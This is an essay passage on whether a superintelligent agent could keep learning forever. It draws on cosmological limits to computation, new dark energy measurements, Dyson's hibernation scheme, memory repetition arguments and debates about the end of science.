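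Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate a limit for the future. They imagine an agent that stays in one place and sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Energy from more than halfway to the horizon can't get back, so the agent can use only an eighth of the volume inside. The expansion weakens the beams on their way, which leaves an eighth of the energy on average. The agent thus receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter within its horizon:

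E = Ω<sub>m</sub>c<sup>5</sup> / (128GH) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules,

where G is the gravitational constant and Ω<sub>m</sub>, about 0.3, is matter's share of all the energy in the universe.

To convert this energy into a number of bits, Krauss and Starkman need the lowest temperature at which a computer can run. The horizon gives off faint radiation at temperature T = ħH/2πk<sub>B</sub>, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. This is a few times 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that would take energy. At temperature T, processing one bit uses at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of energy. Dividing E by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits.

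The result is close to Lloyd's figure, but it counts the bits that an agent in one place can process from now on. The agent could instead have distant machines do the computing and send back only their answers. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this would achieve about a sixth as much, because each machine has limited time before it loses contact with the agent.

Most of the estimate's assumptions favour the agent. It assumes that the machines leave today, waste nothing, and can convert dark matter into energy, which nobody knows how to do. Dark matter makes up about five-sixths of all matter. But the estimate may assume too much energy per bit, since reversible computation could in principle avoid using that energy.

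An agent that did use this energy could never take even a 400-bit memory through all of its roughly 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup> states, however long it lasted. It would terminate before then, though it might run out of discoveries that interested it even sooner.

### If dark energy changes

The calculation of 10<sup>120</sup> bits assumes that dark energy stays constant, but recent measurements have cast some doubt on this. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps the positions of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times.

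DESI's results of March 2025 favoured dark energy that changes over time. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) puts the evidence at 3.1σ when DESI's data are combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, and at 2.8σ to 4.2σ when supernova data are added, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 4.2σ discrepancy about once in 37,000 tries. Physicists usually claim a discovery only at 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 1.7 million tries.

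The evidence has since weakened, and Lahav and Shah judge it "Not Proven". They report that better calibration of the supernovae has reduced the highest figures to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, or about one chance in 700 to one in 1,500. In one analysis, 3.2σ amounts to odds of only 5 to 1 in favour of change.

The galaxy measurements have held up well. In *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations*, Sanders, Seo and colleagues (2026) combined DESI's overlapping galaxy samples differently and found the same preference for changing dark energy. Cosmologists still disagree about what it means. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by the result, while George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted it. The Euclid space telescope should provide its first results on dark energy in 2027, according to *Euclid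 mission data release spans more than 900mn galaxies* (2026).

If dark energy changes, the effect on the agent depends on how much. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. For other constant values of w, the density falls as a<sup>−3(1+w)</sup>, so the condition for a horizon, n below 2, becomes w below −1/3. In the fits that Lahav and Shah collect, w is about −0.7 to −0.8 today and rising. If w stopped rising there, dark energy would thin out slowly, but the agent would still have a horizon and only finite energy within it.

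If w kept rising along the fitted line, matter would dominate again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion would slow towards zero without ever stopping. The agent would have no permanent horizon, and new galaxies would keep coming into view, so the supply of astronomical facts would grow. The limit of 10<sup>120</sup> bits would also disappear, because it is proportional to 1/H<sup>2</sup> and H would fall towards zero. Dyson's plan to survive on finite energy by hibernating would have one fewer obstacle. The premise that resources are finite would then depend on Krauss and Starkman's less secure argument about collecting machines. But the fitted line summarises past expansion, and no established theory requires dark energy to continue along it.

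The expansion is less likely to reverse into a collapse, or Big Crunch, which Schilling calls a "remote possibility". Lahav and Shah say a collapse would require a negative cosmological constant, or a closed universe whose dark energy faded away, and the data favour neither. A collapse would probably destroy the agent, except in special models like those Deutsch describes.

Dark energy could also grow stronger, with w below −1. The horizon would then shrink and its temperature would rise. Krauss and Starkman find much tighter limits on computing in this case. If w stayed below −1 for long enough, dark energy would tear even atoms apart.

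### Baby universes and wormholes

Krauss and Starkman describe one possible way around their limits. Strong gravity might change the shape of space enough for information to cross otherwise impassable boundaries. An agent might create a "baby universe", a region of space that branches off from ours, by making a wormhole or a black hole or by colliding hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles. Conscious life might then arise in the new universe, or the agent might move unlimited information into or out of it. Krauss and Starkman call these ideas "vastly more speculative" than anything else they discuss.

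To keep learning from a baby universe it had made, an agent would have to enter it with its memory intact, or at least get answers back. New life arising there wouldn't be enough. A single new universe might also offer only another finite supply of things to learn, in which case the agent would have to keep making new ones forever.

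## Whether thought could continue forever without repeating itself

A finite store of energy does not by itself limit how many thoughts an agent can have. If each thought uses less energy than the one before, the total energy used can be finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. In 1979 Dyson worked out how an agent might do this in a universe that keeps cooling as it expands.

### Dyson's scheme

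Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on a mind's structure, not on the particular molecules it is made of. A mind could then move into whatever material best suits a cold universe, such as a computer or a cloud of charged dust. If it needed particular molecules, it would also need warmth and liquid water, and it would die when its galaxy ran out of fuel.

Dyson adds a "scaling hypothesis". Suppose someone copies a living creature, quantum state by quantum state, but reduces all its energies and the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor. According to the hypothesis, the copy would be alive and have the same experiences, only slower by that factor. The idea is plausible because systems with lower energies change more slowly in quantum mechanics, but he admits that no experiment can test it at present.

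It follows that the right measure of a creature's lifetime is its subjective time, the total amount of thinking it does:

u = f ∫ T dt,

where T is the creature's temperature and t is ordinary time. Dyson chooses the constant f so that a human at 300 kelvin has one "moment of consciousness" per second.

The creature's use of energy falls faster than its speed of thought. Each thought gives off heat in proportion to the temperature, and the number of thoughts per second is also proportional to the temperature, so

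power = k<sub>B</sub> f Q T<sup>2</sup>.

Here Q is the entropy the creature produces in each moment, which serves as a measure of its complexity. Dyson estimates Q at about 10<sup>23</sup> bits for one human and 10<sup>33</sup> for humanity. A creature that halves its temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

Cooling would be enough if the agent could always get rid of its waste heat. But as the temperature T drops, the most heat a radiator can give off falls as T<sup>3</sup>, faster than the agent's heat production. Below a certain temperature, the agent would produce more heat than it could lose. This temperature is higher for a more complex agent and lower for one with more electrons in its radiator.

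Dyson's solution is hibernation. The agent is awake for only a fraction g of the time, but its radiator gives off heat continuously. If g falls in proportion to T, average heat production also falls as T<sup>3</sup>, and the radiator can keep up.

Now let T and g both fall as t<sup>−p</sup>. The average rate of thought is proportional to gT, and the average power to gT<sup>2</sup>. From the present time t<sub>0</sub> to infinity, this gives

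total thought ∝ ∫ t<sup>−2p</sup> dt, which is infinite if p ≤ 1/2, and

total energy ∝ ∫ t<sup>−3p</sup> dt, which is finite if p > 1/3.

If p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2, the agent has an infinite subjective lifetime on a finite store of energy.

Dyson's example uses p = 3/8. When the universe is 256 times its present age, an agent that started at 300 kelvin has cooled to about 38 kelvin, an eighth of its original temperature. It is awake an eighth of the time and thinks at an eighth of its original speed, so its average rate of thought has fallen to 1/64 of the original and its average power use to 1/512. By then it has spent half its energy, and the rest will last forever. Dyson estimates that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live this way indefinitely on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

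The scheme needs a universe that cools. Dyson found that in a collapsing universe, which heats up, an agent would need infinite energy for even a finite amount of thought. But the physicist Frank Tipler argues that a civilisation could manipulate the collapse to gain enough energy for an infinite subjective lifetime, according to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*.

### Obstacles to hibernation

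Dyson wrote almost twenty years before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, radiation from the cosmological horizon sets a minimum temperature. Krauss and Starkman point out that each thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only finitely many thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson's own 2004 conclusion that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

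In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, the physicists Freese and Kinney show that whether the horizon's temperature stops Dyson's agent depends on the kind of acceleration. If w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, stays constant at any value above −1, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/t. The agent cools no faster than t<sup>−1/2</sup>, so the horizon's temperature never stops it. If the DESI measurements are right and w settles above −1, this objection would therefore no longer apply, even though the expansion kept accelerating. Freese and Kinney add that a quantum computer might do exponentially more thinking with the same energy, but it couldn't make a finite total infinite.

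Krauss and Starkman have other objections that would apply in any expanding universe. One is that a hibernating agent needs an alarm clock. In a popular article, they imagine a clock made of two balls that start far apart, drift together and ring a bell when they collide. To sleep longer, the agent has to release the balls more slowly. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely the balls can have both a position and a speed, so at low enough speeds they may miss each other and the agent would never wake.

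They concede that some other clock might avoid this limit, but say nobody has proposed one that would work forever on finite energy. A superintelligent agent might devise one, but it would find breakdowns harder to avoid, because any device with a finite number of parts has some chance of failing through a quantum fluctuation, and no one would be awake to repair it.

The agent would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings. In a universe dominated by matter, the density of photons in the background radiation falls as 1/t<sup>2</sup>, so each particle in the agent would meet, on average, only a finite number of them over all future time. The agent would also find it harder to give off heat, because a radiator has discrete energy levels and almost stops radiating when its typical thermal energy falls below the gap between them. The radiator could avoid this only by growing as the universe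 expands.

These arguments persuaded some other cosmologists. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes from them that an eternal civilisation seems impossible even in principle. But the case is strongest for a universe with a cosmological constant, where the minimum temperature follows directly from the horizon. In other universes, Krauss and Starkman must assume that no agent will find a better clock or radiator.

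### Reversible computation and the cost of forgetting

An agent that keeps learning eventually fills its memory and has to erase some of it. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 of heat, a limit now called Landauer's principle. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, but under the basic laws of physics, two different states of the world can't become the same state. The difference between them is therefore carried into the random motion of the surroundings as heat. The minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature and about 2 × 10<sup>−53</sup> joules at the temperature of the cosmological horizon.

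Computing doesn't have to erase anything, however. An adding machine that replaces 3 and 5 with 8 loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6, but if it keeps the 3 along with the 8, subtraction recovers the 5. The physicist Charles Bennett showed how to carry out any computation in reversible steps like this. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards to undo the intermediate results. Such a machine has no minimum energy per step, but it has to run slowly to save energy.

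Krauss and Starkman reply that reversible computation works only if the agent stays in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and never discards information. They think the expansion of the universe eventually makes equilibrium impossible, because the agent loses thermal contact. Once answers and observations have filled its memory, the agent also has to erase something to record anything new.

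An agent that never erased anything could only rearrange the data it already had. Krauss and Starkman allow that this might be "nirvana", but they don't think it should count as life. The agent could still have new thoughts for a very long time by working out consequences of its data. It would have to repeat itself only when it ran out of arrangements.

### Dyson's appeal to analog memory

In Krauss and Starkman's most general argument, an agent that gives off heat whenever it computes ends each computation with less energy than before. To compute forever, it would need an endless series of lower and lower energy levels, which no finite system has.

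Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepts that the argument holds for digital life, which stores information in discrete states separated by fixed energy gaps. When the thermal energy falls far below these gaps, a digital agent can't process information, though it may still hold it. Dyson denies that the argument applies to analog life, which stores information in quantities that vary continuously.

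His example is a cloud of dust grains in space, held together by electric and magnetic forces. The cloud has to expand as it cools, which gives each grain more possible states. The number of states is proportional to the volume a grain can move in times the range of momenta it can have. If the cloud's width is L, the volume grows as L<sup>3</sup>. The temperature falls as 1/L, and a grain's typical momentum is proportional to the square root of the temperature. The range of momenta in three dimensions therefore shrinks as L<sup>−3/2</sup>, and the number of states grows as L<sup>3/2</sup>. When the cloud becomes four times as wide, each grain has eight times as many states, which is three more bits of memory.

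Dyson wanted a growing memory from the start. In 1979 he wrote that "to be immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory", because an immortal would eventually have to erase every trace of its origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory can't grow forever if the agent has a fixed number of atoms, so he suggested storing information in the angle between two stars instead. As the stars move apart, the number of digits to which an observer could measure the angle would grow as the logarithm of time.

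Logarithmic growth in memory is very slow, but it would be enough to avoid repetition. If a memory gains one bit each time the age of the universe, t, doubles, its number of possible states also doubles, so the number of states grows in proportion to t. In Dyson's example with p = 3/8, the total number of thoughts grows only as t<sup>1/4</sup>, so the agent would never run out of new states. However, it could permanently record only an ever smaller share of its thoughts, and Dyson accepts that this severely limits how fast it could gain permanent knowledge.

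Krauss and Starkman answered that "over the long haul life is digital". Freese and Kinney agree with Dyson about energy levels. They argue that the size of the horizon sets the lowest energy available to a system, so a growing horizon keeps adding lower levels. They call this argument speculative and aren't sure that such a system would be finite. They disagree with Dyson about memory, holding that an agent in an accelerating universe can store only finitely many memories, even if it can think forever, because it can't reach the material for more. Dyson meant his cloud to show that more memory doesn't require more material.

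The physicist Lee Smolin, quoted in *Re: "analog computer" = useless hypothesis?*, proposed storing information in a system's topology, the features that stretching doesn't change, such as whether a loop has a knot in it. Cooling and expansion would not degrade such a record. This might protect old memories, but it would not by itself make room for new ones.

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, analog memory would not make Dyson's scheme work. The cloud could not grow wider than the horizon, and the limit of about 4 × 10<sup>122</sup> bits inside the horizon applies to every kind of memory.

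### The repetition argument

Suppose an agent computes forever with a memory that can't grow. A memory of N bits has 2<sup>N</sup> possible states. If the agent is deterministic and receives nothing from outside, its present state fixes its next one. After 2<sup>N</sup> steps it must have been in some state twice. Whatever followed that state the first time will follow it again, so the agent will repeat the same loop forever.

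An agent with 3 bits of state has eight possible states, so it returns to an earlier one within eight steps and repeats itself from there. The state must include everything that affects what the agent does next, such as any clock or notebook it uses.

Krauss and Starkman apply this reasoning to any civilisation that can collect only finitely many particles and bits. Finney (2002) draws the same conclusion in *Re: LANL Abstract*, a mailing-list reply to the announcement of Freese and Kinney's paper. He says that an agent with finite memory ends in "an infinite loop", and that living forever would require hardware with infinitely many states.

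If the agent computes reversibly, no two of its states lead to the same next state, so it can begin to repeat itself only by returning to the exact state it started in. An agent that began in ignorance would eventually lose everything it had learned, then make the same discoveries again in the same order.

An agent that made some of its choices by tossing a coin might pass through its 2<sup>N</sup> states in an order that never settled into a cycle. Once it had been in all of them, though, every later state would be a repeat. Its history could still form a new sequence, but it could never remember more of that sequence than fits in N bits.

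### How long a loop could take

The repetition argument applies only if the agent computes long enough to run out of new states. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the agent can probably perform only about 10<sup>120</sup> operations. Even a 400-bit memory, which could store about fifty letters of ordinary text, has more possible states than that.

A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup> states, so visiting them all would take 10<sup>181</sup> times as many steps as the agent has. Schmidhuber estimated that half a human brain's synapses can store 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. The number of states of a memory that size has about 90 trillion digits. Doubling the agent's energy would let it exhaust a memory only one bit larger.

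An agent of any interesting size with finite memory must therefore repeat itself only if it can compute for a nearly unlimited number of steps. This might happen with perfectly reversible computation, or with Dyson's scheme if the scheme works but memory can't grow. If each step uses at least some fixed amount of energy, the agent will stop before it has to repeat itself.

The agent may still repeat itself much earlier than it has to. A badly designed machine can enter a loop within a few steps, however large its memory. If a designer picked each state's successor at random, the machine would typically enter a loop after about 2<sup>N/2</sup> steps, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people is likely to include two with the same birthday. With 400 bits, the loop would close after about 10<sup>60</sup> steps, well within the limit, so the agent would need about 800 bits to be reasonably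 safe.

A machine can easily avoid exact repetition by including a counter. If 400 bits of its memory only count steps, it will never be in the same state twice before its energy runs out. But the rest of its memory could be cycling through the same ten thoughts, in which case its thinking would have reached repetition, and therefore stasis, almost immediately.

### Poincaré recurrence and outside influence

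The loop is a simple case of a result that the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved in 1890. An isolated mechanical system with a fixed energy, confined to a limited region, will almost always eventually return as close as one likes to its starting state. The time this takes is called the Poincaré recurrence time. For a deterministic machine with N bits, it is at most 2<sup>N</sup> steps.

If everything inside the cosmological horizon behaved as one isolated system with 4 × 10<sup>122</sup> bits, it might also recur, after up to about 10<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup> steps. The agent would have run out of usable energy long before then. A recurrence might recreate the agent by chance, but with only its old memories.

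Part of a larger system can go longer without repeating than it could alone, because the rest of the system influences it. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) uses this to define open-ended change in finite systems. It divides a system into an "organism" and its environment. The organism shows *unbounded evolution* if the sequence of its states, or of the rules it follows, continues without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an equivalent isolated system. It shows *innovation* if no isolated system of the same size could produce the same sequence of states by following a single fixed rule. An organism must meet both conditions to count as open-ended.

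They tested these definitions on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, rules. A closed ring of w cells that keeps to one rule must repeat within 2<sup>w</sup> steps, and most do so far sooner.

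Adams and colleagues tested three ways of changing the organism's rule as it ran. In the first, random noise changed the rule. In the second, the state of a separate eight-cell automaton set the rule directly. In the third, the program compared at each step how often each three-cell pattern appeared in the organism and in its environment. If a pattern present in the organism was at least as common there as in the environment, the program reversed the rule's outcome for that pattern.

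The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Organism's width | Fixed rule | Random changes | Environment alone sets the rule | Organism and equally wide environment | Organism and environment 2.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.42 | 42.47 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.05 | 11.54 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.76 | 10.43 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
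| 7 | 0 | 0.00047 | 0.7 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Most runs with changing rules were innovative, but few went beyond the recurrence time without repeating. Open-ended runs became rare as the organism grew if the rule changed randomly or depended only on the environment, and Adams and colleagues found none at a width of eight. Organisms whose rules changed randomly all ended up alternating between all cells on and all cells off. When the rule depended on both the organism and the environment, open-ended runs remained more common in larger organisms than in the other two cases, and a wider environment produced more of them.

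"Unbounded" is a strong term for these results, because an organism of seven cells qualifies by lasting only 128 steps without repeating. It also has only 128 states, so a longer sequence must revisit some of them in a different order. If the environment is finite and deterministic, the combined system must eventually repeat too. When the organism and environment have seven cells each, they have 2<sup>7</sup> states each and there are 2<sup>8</sup> rules. That makes 2<sup>22</sup> combinations, so the whole system must repeat within about 4.2 million steps.

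An agent could likewise delay repeating itself by drawing on its surroundings, as long as they kept changing and it had the energy to observe them. The experiments don't measure whether an organism learns anything from its environment, which could be as uninformative as static on a screen.

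## Whether the search for the laws of nature would end

An agent that keeps observing its surroundings may eventually find that everything it sees obeys laws it already knows. Since the 1960s, several scientists and writers have argued that human science is close to this point. Some of their arguments would also apply to an agent without human limits.

### Stent and the end of progress

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress in the sciences and the arts was about to end. He had already seen his own field run out of deep questions. As Stent recalls in a memoir, he went to Caltech in 1948 to study viruses that infect bacteria, hoping to find new laws of physics in living things. One strain of virus could attach to its host only after contact with the amino acid tryptophan. Max Delbruck, who led the group, suspected that ordinary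 chemistry couldn't explain this, but Stent and a colleague found that it could. By 1961 biologists also understood, in outline, how cells copy and read DNA, again without needing new laws. Stent later switched to studying the brain.

Dickerson and Delbruck reviewed Stent's book in 1970. According to Delbruck's summary, Stent thought that chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left. He considered physics and mathematics open-ended, but he thought physics experiments were becoming too expensive and it was less and less clear what physicists were trying to find out. He also thought evolution might not have equipped the human brain for the future problems of mathematics. He expected discoveries to mean less to people as they became more abstract, so people would lose interest in making more.

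Dickerson complains that Stent gives opposite reasons for the same conclusion, predicting that chemistry and biology will end because their subject matter is finite and that physics will end because its subject matter is infinite. But the sciences can end in different ways. Research on a finite subject can end in completion, while research on an infinite one can still stop because people lose interest, which is saturation, or because they run out of money, which resembles termination. The argument from finite subject matter applies to a superintelligent agent as much as to humans, but the arguments from cost and from the human brain apply much less.

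Dickerson also compares Stent to a Neolithic farmer who measures progress by the number of newly domesticated species. The farmer would soon conclude that progress had stopped, and would never think of writing or metalwork. This is a good reply to the claim that all progress will end, but a weaker one to the claim that one kind of discovery will end, because early farmers did domesticate most of the suitable species and then found few others.

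### Horgan's argument

The best-known version of the case is in John Horgan's book *The End of Science* (1996). His *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997) restates it and answers ten objections. His argument has three main premises.

1. Science discovers truths about the world. Its present account, from quarks to galaxies and from the big bang to human evolution, is essentially correct and will still stand in 1,000 years.
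2. A discovery is more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time. Scientists have already made the most fundamental discoveries, such as quantum mechanics and general relativity.
3. The questions that remain are either answerable but about details, or profound but unanswerable.

Horgan concludes that future research will fill in existing theories without bringing another revolution. He says scientists who want more will turn to "ironic science", his term for speculation that no experiment can check. His main example is string theory, which describes objects so small that probing them directly would require an accelerator 1,000 light years around.

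The second premise is easier to defend than it looks because of how "fundamental" is defined. A law is more fundamental the more widely it applies, and quantum mechanics applies everywhere and always. A new law could therefore be as fundamental as quantum mechanics but not more so, and there could be any number of such laws.

Horgan wrote in 1997 that he hoped for a discovery as important as the expansion of the universe but didn't expect one. The next year, astronomers found that the expansion was speeding up. The discovery is about as fundamental as one can be by Horgan's definition, since dark energy seems to fill all of space. He could reply that it overturned nothing, because a cosmological constant fits within general relativity. His prediction that no theory will be overturned has therefore held up better than his prediction that filling in details would lead to no great discovery.

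Horgan doesn't expect completion. He says science "can never quench our curiosity", because people will keep wondering what came before the big bang and why anything exists. Saturation doesn't fit well either, since the unanswered questions are the ones that interest people most. The ending he expects is as hard to classify as that of his godlike computer.

### Finite, findable and nearly found

Time reported that the geneticist Bentley Glass, in his farewell speech as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said the laws of life are "finite in number and comprehensible to us in the main now". This combines three claims: the laws are finite, humans can find them, and humans have nearly done so. Each can be doubted separately, since the laws might be finite but too hard to find, or endless even if each one is easy to find.

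If the laws of nature are finite and a superintelligent agent can find them all, its search will end regardless of how close humans already are to finding them. Most of Horgan's evidence concerns how far human science has got, so it is more relevant to when the search might end than to whether it must.

The agent could probably find laws that humans can't. Horgan thinks evolution shaped humans to breed, not to discover deep truths. His *End of Science Meme Infects Edge Website Again* quotes a similar suggestion that some aspects of reality may require a "post-human intellect", just as geometry is beyond other primates. This is a reason for pessimism about human science, but a superintelligent agent would have such an intellect.

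The agent could also overcome some of the practical obstacles. A ring 1,000 light years around is far too large for humans to build, but it would fit easily inside the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across. Each particle in the machine would carry about two billion joules, roughly the energy of half a tonne of TNT. Krauss and Starkman estimate that an agent could collect more than 10<sup>67</sup> joules. No one knows whether such a machine could work, but its size and energy needs don't rule it out.

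Horgan also says that nobody can tell how likely life was to arise, because we have only one history of life to study. An agent that could inspect a billion planets would not have this problem, but it would still have only one universe to study, so it might never learn how likely the universe was. A new law would not explain why anything exists either, since the law itself would need explaining.

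It is harder to tell whether the number of laws is finite, because no experiment can show that there are no more laws to find. Physicists often discover laws by colliding particles at higher energies, which lets them study smaller distances. The most powerful accelerator would need about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much energy per particle to reach the Planck length, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects should both matter. Many physicists expect that a collision with still more energy would make a black hole, and that adding energy would only make it larger. If so, this method would stop revealing smaller distances after about fifteen more tenfold increases in energy. Other laws might still be undiscovered, such as those of forces too weak to notice.

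Even if nature had infinitely many laws, an agent with finite resources could find only finitely many of them, so an endless supply of laws would not by itself keep it learning forever. The agent could collect only a finite record of observations, and a finite description can always reproduce a finite record, since at worst the description is the record itself. The agent could not tell from this argument when its search would end.

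### What the physicists of 1900 got wrong

The most common reply to Horgan is that physicists around 1900 also thought their field was nearly complete, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Horgan answers that they didn't, because they were still arguing about questions as basic as whether atoms exist. He is right that there was no consensus, but at least one prominent physicist did express that view. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the grand underlying principles, and he quoted a colleague's remark that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place. Seven years earlier, Michelson had helped carry out an experiment with a surprising result that relativity would later explain.

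This mistake shows that a leading scientist can think a subject is almost finished when it isn't. That is a good reason to distrust the claim that humans have nearly found the laws, especially since physicists still don't know what dark matter and dark energy are. But it doesn't show that there are infinitely many laws. If the reader in the library doesn't know how many books it has, she could wrongly announce every evening for years that she has nearly finished, but because the number of books is finite, she will eventually be right.

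Horgan adds that modern science is only a few hundred years old, so its rapid progress may be a brief exception. His *Discover* article *The Final Frontier* cites the historian Henry Adams's related observation that knowledge begets more knowledge. If discovery speeds itself up and there is also a limit, science might be moving fastest just before it stops. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence about whether the end is near or far, since science would move fast in either case.

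Horgan has since become less sure of his first premise. In *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023), he describes studying the mathematics of quantum mechanics and finding that experts can't agree on what the theory means. He now wonders whether such theories are only tools for predicting the results of experiments, and whether many others might work as well or better. The agent would learn something new about the world from a better theory, but not from one that made exactly the same predictions, because it couldn't find out by experiment which one was true.

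### Machine science

The last chapter of Horgan's *The End of Science* is about the end of "machine science", the search for knowledge by superintelligent machines. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, Horgan asks again what such a machine would do if it had merged with all others into one mind and had no one left to compete with or to love. Dyson guessed that the machine would be a scientist and that its work would never end.

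In a 1993 interview described in *Freeman Dyson's Disturbing Scientific Theology* (Horgan, 2024), Dyson reasoned that because the laws of physics are mathematical, it is plausible that physics is as open-ended as mathematics. But this doesn't follow, as McCarthy's example of physicists in the Game of Life shows. Dyson also called mathematics "inconsistent", but Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems and shows that they are incomplete. Dyson admitted to Horgan that his view was partly wishful thinking.

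Horgan, who imagined a godlike computer going mad over why anything exists, says in an interview with Flux (2026) that more intelligence would only make such a machine more baffled by its own existence. Even if he is right, being unable to answer that question wouldn't prevent the machine from answering others.

A machine might also do what Horgan calls ironic science. In *Facing the End of Science*, he quotes the physicist Peter Woit, who imagines machines replacing human theorists and performing "ever more complex, elaborate and meaningless calculations". If no experiment could test their theories, the machines would learn mathematics but not which laws are true.

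Thirty years after his book appeared, Horgan thinks it "wasn't gloomy enough". Horgan (2026), in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, points to unreliable research, exaggerated claims, funding cuts, and the failure to find a unified theory of physics. He also doubts that AI will bring genuine breakthroughs, partly because his students rely on it too much and scientists use it to produce many poor papers. In the Flux interview he says that theories of consciousness have multiplied instead of converging, but he allows that quantum computing might have revolutionary consequences. Most of these complaints are about how humans conduct and fund research, so they give little reason to think that a superintelligent agent would run out of laws to find. If the big questions are still open, it would have more to discover.

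### Answers that create questions

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch gives a more general reason to expect endless discovery. He describes a problem as a conflict between ideas. People solve it by finding a better explanation, which often applies far beyond the original problem. There it may conflict with other ideas, creating a new and better problem. General relativity, for example, resolved the conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity but turned out to conflict with quantum mechanics.

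Deutsch also argues that no explanation can be final. If someone proposed a theory as the foundation of everything, one could always ask why that theory was true instead of another. Horgan agrees that such questions will remain but thinks nobody can answer them. Deutsch thinks that with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow. The history of physics fits his account well, but it doesn't show that every future explanation will lead to another conflict. Even if a better problem always exists, an agent may lack the energy to solve it.

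The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reaches a similar conclusion from Immanuel Kant's principle that every answer drawn from experience raises a new question. This happens, Rescher argues, because questions depend on what people already believe. Nobody could ask how fast plutonium decays before knowing that plutonium might exist. A discovery can also make old questions disappear. Physicists stopped asking what the ether was made of once they stopped believing in it. On this view, even if scientists answered every question they can currently ask, their answers would let them ask others.

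Horgan accepts Kant's principle, at least in practice, but replies that most of the new questions science can answer are about details, such as when human ancestors began to walk upright. Some scientists compare science to chess, whose simple rules allow an almost endless number of games, and Horgan grants that the comparison has some validity for applied science. An agent could also learn from the consequences of known laws, some of which may be impossible to predict without running the process because of computational irreducibility, but this is separate from the search for laws. The issue for that search is whether the questions could go on forever without leading to another deep discovery.

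Kant's principle that every answer raises a new question could hold even if each answer were just one more digit of a known quantity. An agent that knows the mass of the electron to twelve digits can ask for the thirteenth, then the fourteenth, and so on.

Yet explaining a small detail can require a new law of nature. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and in the nineteenth century astronomers found that it turned about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. The discrepancy seemed minor until general relativity explained it. An agent can't always tell in advance which more precise measurement will require a new law.

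Whether the search would end therefore depends on how quickly the chance of finding a new law falls. If the next digit has a 1 in 2 chance of revealing one, the digit after it 1 in 4, then 1 in 8 and so on, the expected number of new laws never exceeds one, however many digits the agent measures. If the chances instead fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected number grows without limit, but so slowly that the agent should expect only about thirteen new laws from a million digits.

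The agent couldn't measure a million digits. When it averages noisy measurements, each further digit usually takes a hundred times as many measurements. Quantum techniques can at best reduce that factor to about ten. If each measurement takes at least one operation, 10<sup>120</sup> operations would yield at most about 120 digits. At the more generous odds, the agent could expect to discover only about four new laws from those digits.

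### How soon discovery would thin out

Rescher applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he proposes that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only as the logarithm of the total effort spent on research, while routine findings grow in proportion to it. This happens, he argues, because scientists first discover what their existing instruments can reveal. To go further, they need higher energies, lower temperatures or more precise measurements, and these cost more each time.

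Under Rescher's law, first-rate discoveries continue at a steady pace if effort grows exponentially, but slow down if effort stays constant. At constant effort, a science that made ten such discoveries between year 1 and year 10 would need until year 100 to make the next ten, and until year 1,000 to make ten more. Rescher expects science to slow down but never end, because logarithms have no upper limit. But an agent in a finite universe can put in only a finite amount of effort, so his law implies that it would make only a finite number of discoveries.

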